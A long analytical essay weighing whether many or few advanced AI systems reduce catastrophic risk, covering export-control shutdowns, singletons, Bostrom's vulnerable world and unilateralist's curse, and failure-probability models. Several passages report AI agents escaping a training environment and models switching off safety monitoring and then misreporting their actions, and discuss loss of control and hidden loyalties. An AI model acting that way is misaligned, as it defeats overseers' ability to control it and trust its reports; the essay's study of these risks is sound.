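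Writers disagree about whether the United States meant to cut off its allies. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as a "kill switch" deliberately aimed at users outside the United States. The law professor Théodore Christakis disagrees in *The Anthropic episode*. According to press reports that he cites, the government first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone. Export controls were the strongest legal tool immediately available, and they happen to distinguish between Americans and foreigners. Americans lost access too, which suggests the order was not meant to single out Europe, but American organisations were the first to get Mythos back.

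Christakis is probably right about the motive, but losing a tool harms a hospital just as much when nobody intended the harm. The case shows that one government could remove a leading model worldwide within hours, without publishing its evidence. It does not show a government using AI to seize power or impose its values. It was also far from a complete cut-off, since foreign users lost two models for less than three weeks and could still use others.

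More American companies would not have solved the problem. The German broadcaster DW reported that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Two companies under one government are not independent sources of supply. Storing the data at home would not have helped either, because hosting on French soil can't stop Washington from switching off an American service, according to the French council.

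A model that a user has already downloaded is much harder to withdraw. The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* reports that the shutdown led to calls in India to adopt open-source and Chinese models. Switching to these models helps only users who download the weights, because those who rent a Chinese model over the internet come to depend on a different government.

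The same independence makes it harder to stop a dangerous model. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, and American export controls can't restrict them. This alternative supply is a benefit of plurality for a company that has lost Fable, but it is also a drawback for officials who believe Fable's abilities are dangerous, because it means the order could not have contained them.

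### Is dispersed power safer in general?

The technologist and writer Ramez Naam contrasts two visions of AI safety. In one, the most trustworthy developers build a single, extremely powerful AI, often called a singleton, before anyone else does. In the other, almost everyone has access to many powerful models and people can defend themselves. Naam expects the second world to have accidents and malicious users, but thinks it would avoid the concentration of power behind some of the worst catastrophes of the last century. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants a singleton, because history gives us reason to fear tyranny, while the fear of runaway AI is based largely on thought experiments.

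The history is more mixed than that. Hitler and Stalin concentrated power within their own countries, and the many rival states around them failed to prevent their crimes. Rival states did end Hitler's rule, but with enormous loss of life and destruction. The record therefore supports the claim that a world of many powers recovers from tyranny better than it supports the claim that such a world avoids it. Runaway AI is also harder to dismiss as a thought experiment now that OpenAI's models have escaped from their test environment. A reader who replied to Naam also objected that nobody would feel safer in a world with a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

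*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds work on decentralised AI, makes the more modest claim that people have neglected the dangers of a single organisation holding ultimate power. It doesn't try to prove that a multipolar world, one with several centres of power, would be safer. An organisation with ultimate power would attract ruthless people, who would fight to run it. It would also be an obvious target for attack or extortion, and it would probably test its AI less thoroughly than many rivals and outsiders would. If other nuclear powers came to believe that one project was about to take over the world, they might attack before it could.

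That last danger would exist even if the project had no such plans, because the belief alone could start a war. Even people who trust the leading developer therefore have a reason to want several developers. But this reason is strongest when one project seems to be pulling ahead, so it supports having rivals of similar strength more than having many weak ones. National models that lag far behind the frontier would do little to reassure a frightened nuclear power.

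The post uses an example from software to show how dispersal can make a system secure. The core of the operating system seL4 gives each component access only to what it needs for its task, so an attacker who takes over one component can't reach the rest. Systems built on it withstood attacks in a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. This security comes from isolating the components, and adding more components would not provide it. AI systems that share the internet, cloud companies and human targets are not isolated from each other in this way.

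Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, reach a similar conclusion from cybernetics. They define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. One requirement is "requisite variety", meaning enough different ways to respond to whatever gets in the way. Humanity has had this variety because its peoples and institutions do things differently and tend to fail for unrelated reasons. Chin and colleagues worry that it is shrinking as institutions hand decisions to a few similar models, and that humanity could therefore lose control even if no AI gains it. By late 2025, three companies held an estimated 88 per cent of the market for language models that businesses connect to their software.

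The extent to which different AI systems fail for unrelated reasons is an empirical question. Even if they do, variety helps only when people can switch from a response that isn't working to one that is. For example, having three AI suppliers doesn't make a hospital more resilient if its software can connect to only one of them.

Chin and colleagues recommend supporting new competitors, but also borrow an idea from bank regulation. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators sorted the most important banks into five levels and required more capital at each higher level. They keep the top level empty to discourage any bank from growing into it. AI companies could likewise face duties that grow with their importance. This would reduce the danger from a dominant company without waiting for new competitors, which may take years to build.

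### A tyranny in every country

Several AI systems could each serve a different tyrant. MacAskill says that a country could use AGI to lock in its own regime even if nobody ruled the world, and that the regime could last indefinitely if the country kept a stable share of global power. This becomes more likely if advanced technology makes defence much easier than attack, because countries could then not conquer each other and their rivalry would no longer bring down regimes. Many independent states would survive, but their citizens might have no way to change them.

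Plurality would still have some value in such a world, because some countries might remain free. They could take in refugees and show that life can be better. By Bales's stricter standard, the danger would have shrunk from an existential catastrophe to a regional one. But a permanent dictatorship over several hundred million people is still a catastrophe, and such dictatorships may be more common in a world with more places where one could begin.

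Such a balance also might not last. MacAskill expects that if AI begins to speed up its own development, even a small lead could become decisive, and one country or alliance would probably become far more powerful than the rest. In that case, dispersing power today would only delay single control, though the delay could still be valuable if countries used it to agree on limits.

### Competition towards the same values

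Rivalry may also wear away the differences that are supposed to protect people. Robin Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) quotes an earlier argument by MacAskill, a leading writer on lock-in. Cultures differ in how well they entrench themselves, so over time the ones that are good at it come to dominate, whatever else they value. MacAskill therefore sees a danger in dispersed power too, and his remedy, as Hanson describes it, is enough central power to halt change for a while and limit competition between values.

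Technology has pushed societies in the same direction before. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of farming, which brought more people together, favoured hierarchy, and probably made people more willing to accept it. AI could work in a similar way. If an assistant that flatters its users keeps more of them, its competitors in any country have a reason to flatter too.

Finnveden and colleagues, however, also give a reason to expect less of this in future. People's values affect how well they fight or trade, so competition favours some values over others. But an AI system that follows its owner's wishes might gather resources equally well for any purpose. A monastery and a hedge fund could use equally capable systems, and neither would have to give up its aims to keep pace.

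This works better for values about what to do with wealth and power than for values that rule out certain ways of getting them. A country that refuses to let weapons choose their own targets, or to watch its citizens constantly, gives up a method that its rivals can use. Competition is therefore likely to weaken these limits before it changes what countries want to do with wealth and power, and the limits matter most for avoiding catastrophe.

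The Foresight post expresses hope that AI will help rivals make and keep agreements. Programs that can read each other's code might check in advance whether the other side will cooperate. MacAskill imagines treaties that AI systems enforce, but each country would have to verify that all of the other's military and police AI obeys the treaty. That would be difficult with governments that keep such systems secret.

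### When cultural difference adds protection

Whether a country keeps access to an AI system depends on who can turn it off, not on how culturally distinct it is. An American open-weight model on a server in Lyon would have kept working in June, while a distinctively French model on an American company's servers might not have.

Separate control of AI systems matters most for preventing a coup, and separate training matters if someone has hidden a loyalty in a model. There is no sign that Llama, the base of many national models, has a secret loyalty, but if it did, the models of a dozen governments might inherit it, whatever language training they had added. Culture helps mainly when a society has a strong tradition of legal limits on its rulers and its developers train models to respect those limits. In a society that prizes obedience to the leader, a model that faithfully reflected local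 values would make a coup easier.

Culturally distinct AI systems could help most against gradual lock-in, in which no one seizes power but everyone comes to rely on advice with the same outlook. A user who switches companies gains little if the advice from both companies' models reflects the same idea of a good life. Models whose advice reflects different ideas would let people compare them, as long as people could access models from other countries and understand them.

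There is some evidence that a single system can shift opinions. Chin and colleagues cite a 2023 field experiment by Gauthier and others on about 5,000 users of the social network X. Turning on the algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative, and the change persisted after they returned to a chronological feed. The experiment involved a feed, not a chatbot, and it did not test whether a second system with a different outlook would have reversed the change.

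A culturally distinct model also has to leave its own society free to change. If a government trains a model to defend tradition and avoid discussing alternatives, the world keeps one more way of life, but the people under that government may lose the chance to live differently.

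## The case for few systems or one

Some decisions put everyone at risk. People who want few advanced AI systems, or only one, think that the more groups can make such a decision independently, the more likely one of them is to get it wrong. They usually accept that concentrated power is also dangerous.

### The singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this position its central concept, the singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and controls major features of its territory, such as taxation. The definition covers a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship as well as one all-powerful AI, which is what people often mean by the word.

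These arrangements could all solve coordination problems, in which each party acts in its own interest and everyone ends up worse off. In an arms race, for example, both sides want to avoid the expense and danger, but neither can safely stop alone.

Rivalry can also push people into gambles they would otherwise refuse. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller, who was working on the American atomic bomb, wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that it would not. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that they had instead shown a 1 per cent chance of ending all life, and that ten more years of study would have settled the matter. The project's leaders would have wanted those ten years, but they might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Hitler wouldn't wait. A singleton would have had no rival to fear, so it could have waited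 for the study to finish.

Bostrom also warns that a bad singleton would have no outside rivals to push it to change, and that an attempt to create a singleton by force could start a war. He suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it. A single highest authority therefore doesn't have to mean that everyone uses the same AI.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

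Bostrom later compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent anything.

Nuclear weapons were a grey ball, because a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have rediscovered it. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people today.

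Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't watch their citizens closely enough to stop every small group, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

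The more damage one use of a technology can do, the fewer people can safely hold it. Bostrom compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people could build a weapon in a year. If the weapon were one small, bulky nuclear bomb, most cities might well survive. If it were a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years, because one team succeeding anywhere would be enough to end it.

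Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction would cut the risk they pose by only 5 or 10 per cent. Suppose that a new weapon might need anything from one attacker to 100,000 to devastate civilisation, and that each of the five orders of magnitude in that range is equally likely. Halving the number of attackers lowers that number by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude (the base-10 logarithm of 2), or 6 per cent of the range. By the same reasoning, cutting the number of careless AI developers from twenty to ten may achieve little if one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe.

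The vulnerable world hypothesis supports restrictions on AI in two ways. A capable model might give many people abilities that only a few experts have now, so each unmonitored copy adds to the risk of disaster. Training a more powerful model could also cause a disaster, since its makers can't be sure how it will behave. More developers means more of these training runs, and if each developer judges the danger separately, the most optimistic one decides whether everyone is exposed to it.

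A single developer could still make a fatal mistake. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. An independent team might have corrected that assumption, but having fewer rivals would not have.

Bostrom thinks that halting technology in general is unrealistic and that changing people's motives would help only a little. He therefore turns to much closer policing within states and a global authority strong enough to make states cooperate. His most extreme illustration is a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would wear round the neck while AI looked for suspicious behaviour. It would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of world output. Bostrom does not say that the protection would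 be worth the danger of oppression.

The aim is to stop anyone from using a dangerous AI ability destructively, which does not require a single model. Strict common control over twenty models could achieve this, and having only one model would not be enough if a billion people used it unmonitored.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. In a reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing small groups becoming able to do more harm, whether with bombs, germs or computer hacking. He also worries that reasoning from extreme but very unlikely cases leads to bad policy.

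In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, David Manheim warns of another way technology can endanger civilisation. Even without a black ball, useful technologies can make it fragile because each comes to depend on many others. A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draught animals, and could often borrow from its neighbours. A modern farm may need satellites, chip factories and remote servers, and its neighbours may depend on the same ones. If a system needs all of its 20 parts, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the system has about an 18 per cent chance of failing. This is a reason not to make everything depend on one AI project. But Manheim also notes that computer networks are robust because engineers designed them to be, so a single project with good backups might be less fragile than several careless ones.

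### Why fewer developers might be easier to control

A world with three or four AI developers would fall well short of a singleton, but it might be easier to keep safe than one with many. Bostrom suggests a similar arrangement for biology, in which governments could have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Inspectors could visit three AI companies that keep their models on their own servers, but not everyone who had downloaded an open-weight model.

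Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the arguments for and against merging all Western work on AGI. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them, so its weights would be harder for spies to steal. But it would also be a more valuable target and might attract more serious attacks. Forethought therefore expects a merger to protect the weights better against less capable thieves than against China, and points out that the US government could require strong security at several companies instead of merging them.

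A long lead also gives a project time to stop and test its systems as they pass human ability, which is when Forethought thinks safety work matters most. Pooling Western chips in one project might lengthen the lead over China. But China might pool its own chips in response, or try to slow the American project by blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China might find it politically hard to pause. Competition between Western companies also has some safety benefits, since it gives them reasons to expose each other's faults and publish safety research.

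Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power, but it considers the question very uncertain. Its researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, lower than many other estimates. Someone who thought that risk was much higher, and expected a merger to reduce it, could reasonably favour one.

OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a training environment, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". This is some evidence that a developer with close rivals can stop, but losing ground to them may make it less willing to do so next time.

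### Proposals for a joint project

In October 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described to staff three ways of governing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Information first reported this in *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, and Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) summarises the story. An international body like the one that inspects nuclear sites could check developers whose models pass a certain threshold, the main laboratories could merge, or one company could get far enough ahead to stop everyone else. Altman prefers the international body and rejects control by one company. But he also told staff that OpenAI could not give up its competitive advantage while it waited for others to coordinate, which is the kind of problem Bostrom describes.

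Although MacAskill worries about lock-in, he tentatively favours a joint project between governments. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he models the project on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and four countries essential to making advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later.

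The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI or whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders. To stop the United States from taking over, every founder would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres and would hold part of the encrypted weights.

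Members would ban the most advanced AI training outside the project. Countries that stayed out but stopped such training would receive cheap access, a share of the equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. This monopoly would let the project slow down at dangerous moments, and MacAskill thinks even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable. A permanent arrangement would replace this one within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

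An obvious drawback of the plan is that AGI would arrive earlier, because the project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts this in return for more control over AGI, but the trade-off is a bad one if China stays out of the project and speeds up too.

Intelsat is also only a partial guide. It faced competition from domestic satellite systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, and it became a private company in 2001, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. A shared monopoly can therefore end peacefully, but Intelsat could not hold its competitors back by force. By contrast, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice.

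Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes less sweeping ideas. In one, the United States would pause frontier development for a month once AI passed agreed thresholds, and invite other countries to draft treaties. In another, a joint project would have a monopoly only on the most dangerous abilities, above all the ability to do AI research. Other developers could still build systems for tasks such as forecasting, which would leave more room for local models.

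AI companies have also begun to discuss common rules. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led body that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, 2026). By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working on it together, according to Digital Journal (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Huxiu reports that in October they still disagreed about whether the body should test models itself.

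On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, but Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it. Three companies under one government can evidently start negotiating, which would be harder for thirty companies under ten governments. The three companies still have not settled the basic terms, though, and a body of American companies would not bind Moonshot or Alibaba.

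The international halt that Barnett and Scher want would go furthest. If nobody could train more powerful AI, the number of developers would matter much less. But every country with enough chips would have to take part, and a halt would not remove the open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

### Whether other systems could contain a failure

The main reply to the case for few systems is that a world with many systems also has many defenders. If one AI system attacks computer networks, others can find and repair the flaws it exploits. If one company's model misleads that company's staff, another company's model may detect the deception. Altman and Brockman call for limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, but they also write that competition helps prevent a concentration of power and that AI helps people defend themselves against cyber threats.

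Two incidents at OpenAI in October show why an outside check could be useful. According to Huxiu, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra wrongly switched off safety alerts and monitoring while helping to repair systems, then gave answers that did not match what they had done. OpenAI had no good explanation. A company that used these models both to do its work and to check that work could easily have missed the problem.

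Whether defenders can contain a failure depends on whether attack or defence takes fewer resources, and on which acts faster. If an attacker needs only one weak point and defenders have to protect thousands, ten defenders can't be relied on to stop one attacker. If a defence is easy to copy, one good defender can protect everyone. Neither extra defenders nor easy copying helps when an attack does its damage before anyone can respond.

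Defenders need to be about as capable as the attacker, so a national model that lags far behind the frontier probably couldn't contain an escaped frontier system. Defenders also don't always need different models. A thousand hospitals could protect themselves with copies of the same model, unless that model was the attacker or had the flaw the attacker was exploiting.

### Cyberattacks and pathogens

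In computer security, one patch can protect everyone who installs it, but many people install it late. Microsoft released a patch for a Windows flaw in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry ransomware used that flaw to lock more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. AI can help people find flaws and write patches faster, but it helps less with old equipment that a hospital can't easily update.

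The ability to find software flaws, which led the US government to restrict Fable in June, helps both attackers and defenders, so it matters who has it first. Bostrom recommends differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. A few leading developers could apply this by giving defenders a new model before releasing it to everyone. The best open-weight models are only months behind, so defenders would not have long, and some might not use that time. Many of WannaCry's victims had not installed a patch released two months before the attack.

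Defence against pathogens is much slower. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and the American company Moderna designed its vaccine within days. But Britain did not authorise the first fully tested vaccine until December, when the official death toll was about 1.5 million. Trials and manufacturing took most of those months, and a second AI system would not have shortened them much.

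Attacks with pathogens have also been difficult so far. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with money and trained scientists, tried and failed to make effective biological weapons before it attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. Expert advice from an AI system might remove some of the obstacles such a group faces, and developers in 2025 could not rule out such help. But their caution shows only that the danger is possible, whereas Hanson asked for a measured trend.

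Defending with many AI systems is therefore more promising against cyberattacks than against pathogens. For pathogens, preventing the attack matters more, which favours keeping the most dangerous abilities in few hands. But some of the best prevention, such as screening orders at companies that make DNA, doesn't depend on the number of AI models.

### Number and cultural difference

Nearly all the arguments for fewer systems are about the number of people or organizations involved. Misuse becomes more likely as more people hold capable models that nobody monitors. Accidents become more likely as more teams train frontier models, and agreement becomes harder as more governments and companies have to consent. A model's language and values don't change any of these numbers.

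The world could have few frontier developers but many culturally distinct systems. Forethought suggests that a central project could do only the pretraining and safety testing, then let private companies fine-tune the model and sell access to it. One company could adapt the model to Thai customs and another to Swiss law.

Cultural difference affects how hard it is to agree. The members of MacAskill's project would have to vote on what values to give its AI, and the nine founders represent only a small part of the world's traditions. Bostrom thinks even a technology that rewarded attacking first would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Those two countries have similar cultures, but countries with similar cultures have often fought, so trust probably matters more than similarity.

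Cultural difference could also help with defence if a system from another society detected an attack or a fault that others missed. That depends on how the system was made. If it began as a copy of the failing model, it may miss the same problems even though it uses a different language.

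## When a second system reduces risk and when it adds to it

Suppose the whole world depends on one AI system that has a 10 per cent chance of a serious failure over some period. If the world instead has five such systems that fail independently of one another, the probability that all five fail is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001, and the probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41.

People who want many AI systems tend to worry about disasters that would need every system to fail, while people who want few tend to worry about disasters that a single failing system could cause. Both can be right about the probabilities, because adding a system can make it less likely that all of them fail and more likely that at least one does.

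The figures are only illustrative. This simple model can show which facts would settle the disagreement, but not how dangerous either world is, because nobody knows how likely an advanced AI system is to fail catastrophically.

### All-fail and one-fail catastrophes

An all-fail catastrophe happens only if every system fails. Gradual value lock-in is close to this, since a single popular model with a different outlook might be enough to prevent it. A one-fail catastrophe can happen if even one system fails. For example, one model could help a terrorist make a pathogen that spreads around the world, even if four other models refused.

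In economics, Hirshleifer (1983) draws a similar distinction in *From weakest-link to best-shot* between public goods that depend on the smallest contribution and those that depend on the largest. Protection against one-fail catastrophes is like a sea wall for which each family on an island builds its own stretch, so the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. Protection against all-fail catastrophes is like several batteries firing at one incoming missile, where a single hit is enough.

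Loss of control is harder to classify. It is a one-fail danger if nothing can stop an escaped system, but closer to an all-fail danger if other systems can. In smaller incidents, harm has already spread beyond the owner of the failing system. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) cites an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a case where one firm's AI agents harmed another firm.

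The table extends the example to other numbers of independent systems, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing.

| Number of systems | Probability that all fail | Probability that at least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.65 |

The second system provides most of the protection. It lowers the probability of an all-fail catastrophe by 0.09 and raises the probability of a one-fail catastrophe by the same amount. A third system lowers the all-fail probability by only a further 0.009 but raises the one-fail probability by a further 0.081. Adding it is worthwhile only if an all-fail catastrophe would do more than nine times as much harm as a one-fail catastrophe. For a fourth system, the harm would have to be more than 81 times as great. Showing that two or three independent systems are worthwhile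 therefore does not by itself justify having one in every country.

### The two-system formula

Real systems differ in how safe they are, and they don't fail independently. A slightly more general version of the model allows for both.

Let the existing system fail with probability p1 and the new one with probability p2, and let r be the probability that both fail. Let a be the harm from an all-fail catastrophe and b the harm from a one-fail catastrophe. When there is only one system, its failure means that every system has failed, so it causes both kinds of harm and the expected harm is (a + b)p1.

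With two systems, the all-fail catastrophe has probability r. The one-fail catastrophe has probability p1 + p2 − r, where subtracting r avoids counting joint failures twice. The expected harm becomes ar + b(p1 + p2 − r). Subtracting the earlier figure gives the change that the second system makes:

b(p2 − r) − a(p1 − r)

The second system reduces risk if this number is negative. The danger it adds is p2 − r, the probability that it fails while the first system works. Having an alternative helps when the first system fails and the second works, which has probability p1 − r.

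If the systems are equally safe, so that each fails with probability p, the change in risk is (b − a)(p − r). The second system then lowers risk if a is larger than b and raises it if b is larger. Correlation between their failures can make the change smaller but can't reverse its direction. If p is 0.1 and the systems are independent, r is 0.01 and the change is 0.09 times (b − a). If they usually fail together and r is 0.09, the change is only 0.01 times (b − a). Two identical copies always fail together, so r equals p and the second copy doesn't change the risk.

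Replacing a monoculture with more varied systems means that failures that used to coincide now happen on separate occasions. This reduces risk if the main danger is a catastrophe that happens only when every system fails, but adds to it if the main danger is one that a single system's failure can cause.

Now suppose the new system is less safe than the old one, as a national model might be if its developer had less money for testing. If p1 is 0.1, p2 is 0.2 and the systems are independent, then r is 0.02 and the change is 0.18b − 0.08a. The second system helps only if a is more than 2.25 times b.

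Correlation makes this worse. If r rises to 0.08, the change is 0.12b − 0.02a, so a must be more than six times b for the second system to reduce risk. In the extreme case, a local model inherits every fault of the foreign model it came from and gains new ones through fine-tuning. It then fails whenever the original does, so it provides no protection. Because r equals p1, the formula reduces to b(p2 − p1), and the local model adds risk however bad an all-fail catastrophe would be.

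The new system may instead be safer than the old one. If p2 is 0.05 and r is 0.02, the change is 0.03b − 0.08a, and the second system helps when a is greater than 0.375b. A safer second system can therefore help even if one-fail catastrophes are more harmful. Researchers have begun to measure how often different models fail together and how well local models keep their safeguards, but a and b are largely matters of judgement.

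Some harms fit neither category because they grow with the number of people who use the failing system. Suppose two independent systems each serve half the world and each has a 10 per cent chance of ruining its users' lives. The expected number of victims is the same as if everyone used one such system. But the probability that everyone suffers falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, while the probability that exactly half do rises from zero to 18 per cent. Someone who cares above all about the survival of civilisation should prefer the two systems, because the unharmed half could help the rest recover.

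### When the most optimistic developer decides

The formula treats failures as accidents, but people also decide to do dangerous things. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg show that well-meaning people can make such decisions too often even if none of them is biased.

Suppose several laboratories can each publish the weights of a powerful model. Publication would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1 on some scale, but nobody knows this. Each laboratory makes its own estimate of the value, with a random error whose standard deviation is 1, and publishes if the estimate is positive. If any one of them publishes, the harm is done even if the others hold back. A laboratory acting alone publishes about 16 per cent of the time. With four laboratories, the probability that at least one publishes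 is about 50 per cent, and with five it is 58 per cent.

The mathematics is the same as for one-fail catastrophes. If each actor has probability p of wrongly going ahead, the probability that at least one of N independent actors does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859, thinking a few rabbits could do little harm. Many others could have done the same. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

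How the actors decide matters at least as much as how many there are. If the five laboratories held a majority vote and kept to the result, three of them would have to make the same mistake for the group to make it. The probability of that is about 3 per cent, much lower than for one laboratory deciding alone. Five independent judgements therefore lower the risk if the laboratories combine them, but raise it if each laboratory acts separately.

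Voting requires the actors to talk to each other and trust each other to comply. Bostrom and colleagues also consider having each actor demand stronger evidence before acting, which requires no communication. In a version of the model where an initiative is as likely to be good as bad, two actors do best if each goes ahead only when its own estimate is above 0.54. For four actors the threshold is 1. The post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* therefore disputes the common belief that the curse is a flaw of collective action for all agents. But a company under commercial pressure has a reason to lower its threshold, and a company that doesn't know how many secret projects exist can't calculate the right one.

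The curse also applies when any one actor can block something good, as each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can. If a sound AI safety treaty needed the consent of ten governments, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty would fail 65 per cent of the time. Many powers can therefore make dangerous releases more likely while also reducing the chance of agreements to prevent them.

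Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice to conform, since much progress has come from people who defied their contemporaries. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would probably have opposed it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. The objection is fair against a general rule of conformity but weaker for catastrophic risk, because the historical record can't include an action that ended civilisation and so makes bold actions look safer than they are.

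The model of the unilateralist's curse also assumes that the actors' errors are independent. If every laboratory relies on the same faulty safety test, five laboratories are hardly more likely to publish than one. Laboratories from different cultures might be less likely to share such an error, which would reduce the risk if they decided by vote but increase it if each acted alone. They might also disagree about what counts as a harm, which the model leaves out because it assumes that everyone is estimating the same value.

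### The case for "neurodivergent" agents

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) make a mathematical case for variety among AI agents in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (*PNAS Nexus*). They argue that perfect alignment is impossible, so people should rely on many agents with different aims to keep each other in check. They call this variety "agentic neurodivergence". For example, one agent might try to produce the best outcomes while another follows strict rules. The differences come from design and instructions, so the work concerns culture only indirectly.

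Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues use the halting problem to conclude that sufficiently general AI is unpredictable and impossible to control fully. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. The *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI* describes an agent that runs another program, and whose answers settle down if that program stops but keep changing if it doesn't. A general test for whether an agent's answers settle down would therefore also solve the halting problem, so no such test can exist.

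The proof rules out a single test that works for every agent, but it may still be possible to prove something about a particular agent, just as programmers can prove that a particular program halts despite the halting problem. A lack of proof doesn't mean that an agent is misaligned.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no test works for every AI but show how to build systems that pass by design. If a network always finishes in a fixed number of steps, and a second program can check whether each answer is acceptable, engineers can connect the two so that a harmless default replaces any answer that fails. Every output then passes the check. The difficulty is writing a checker that captures what people want. The guarantee can also fail when an agent runs in a loop, unless something forces the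 loop to end.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) is more pessimistic in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. An exhaustive search can in principle verify a fixed, finite system, but the search may take hopelessly long, as it would for chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions. If a system rewrites itself, no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will survive the next change. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) likewise finds that no fixed formal verifier can certify every case that complies with a policy, though it may still certify many of them.

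Even the pessimistic results about proving AI safety give no reason to prefer many systems. If nobody can prove that one general AI will stay safe, the same is true of the AI systems meant to restrain it. Gumbau Mezquita argues that an AI supervisor capable of auditing a general AI would have to be a general AI too, so the same limits would apply to it.

#### The debate experiment

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also tested how AI models influence each other. They ran ten debates on questions such as euthanasia, free speech, and how to stop the exploitation of nature "even if it requires radical changes to human civilisation". In one group, a human expert tried to provoke models they classed as proprietary, including ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. The other group consisted of open models, two of which, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, were told to be subversive. A debate ended after 50 comments,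 45 minutes or three repetitive turns. The researchers analysed 1,029 comments in all.

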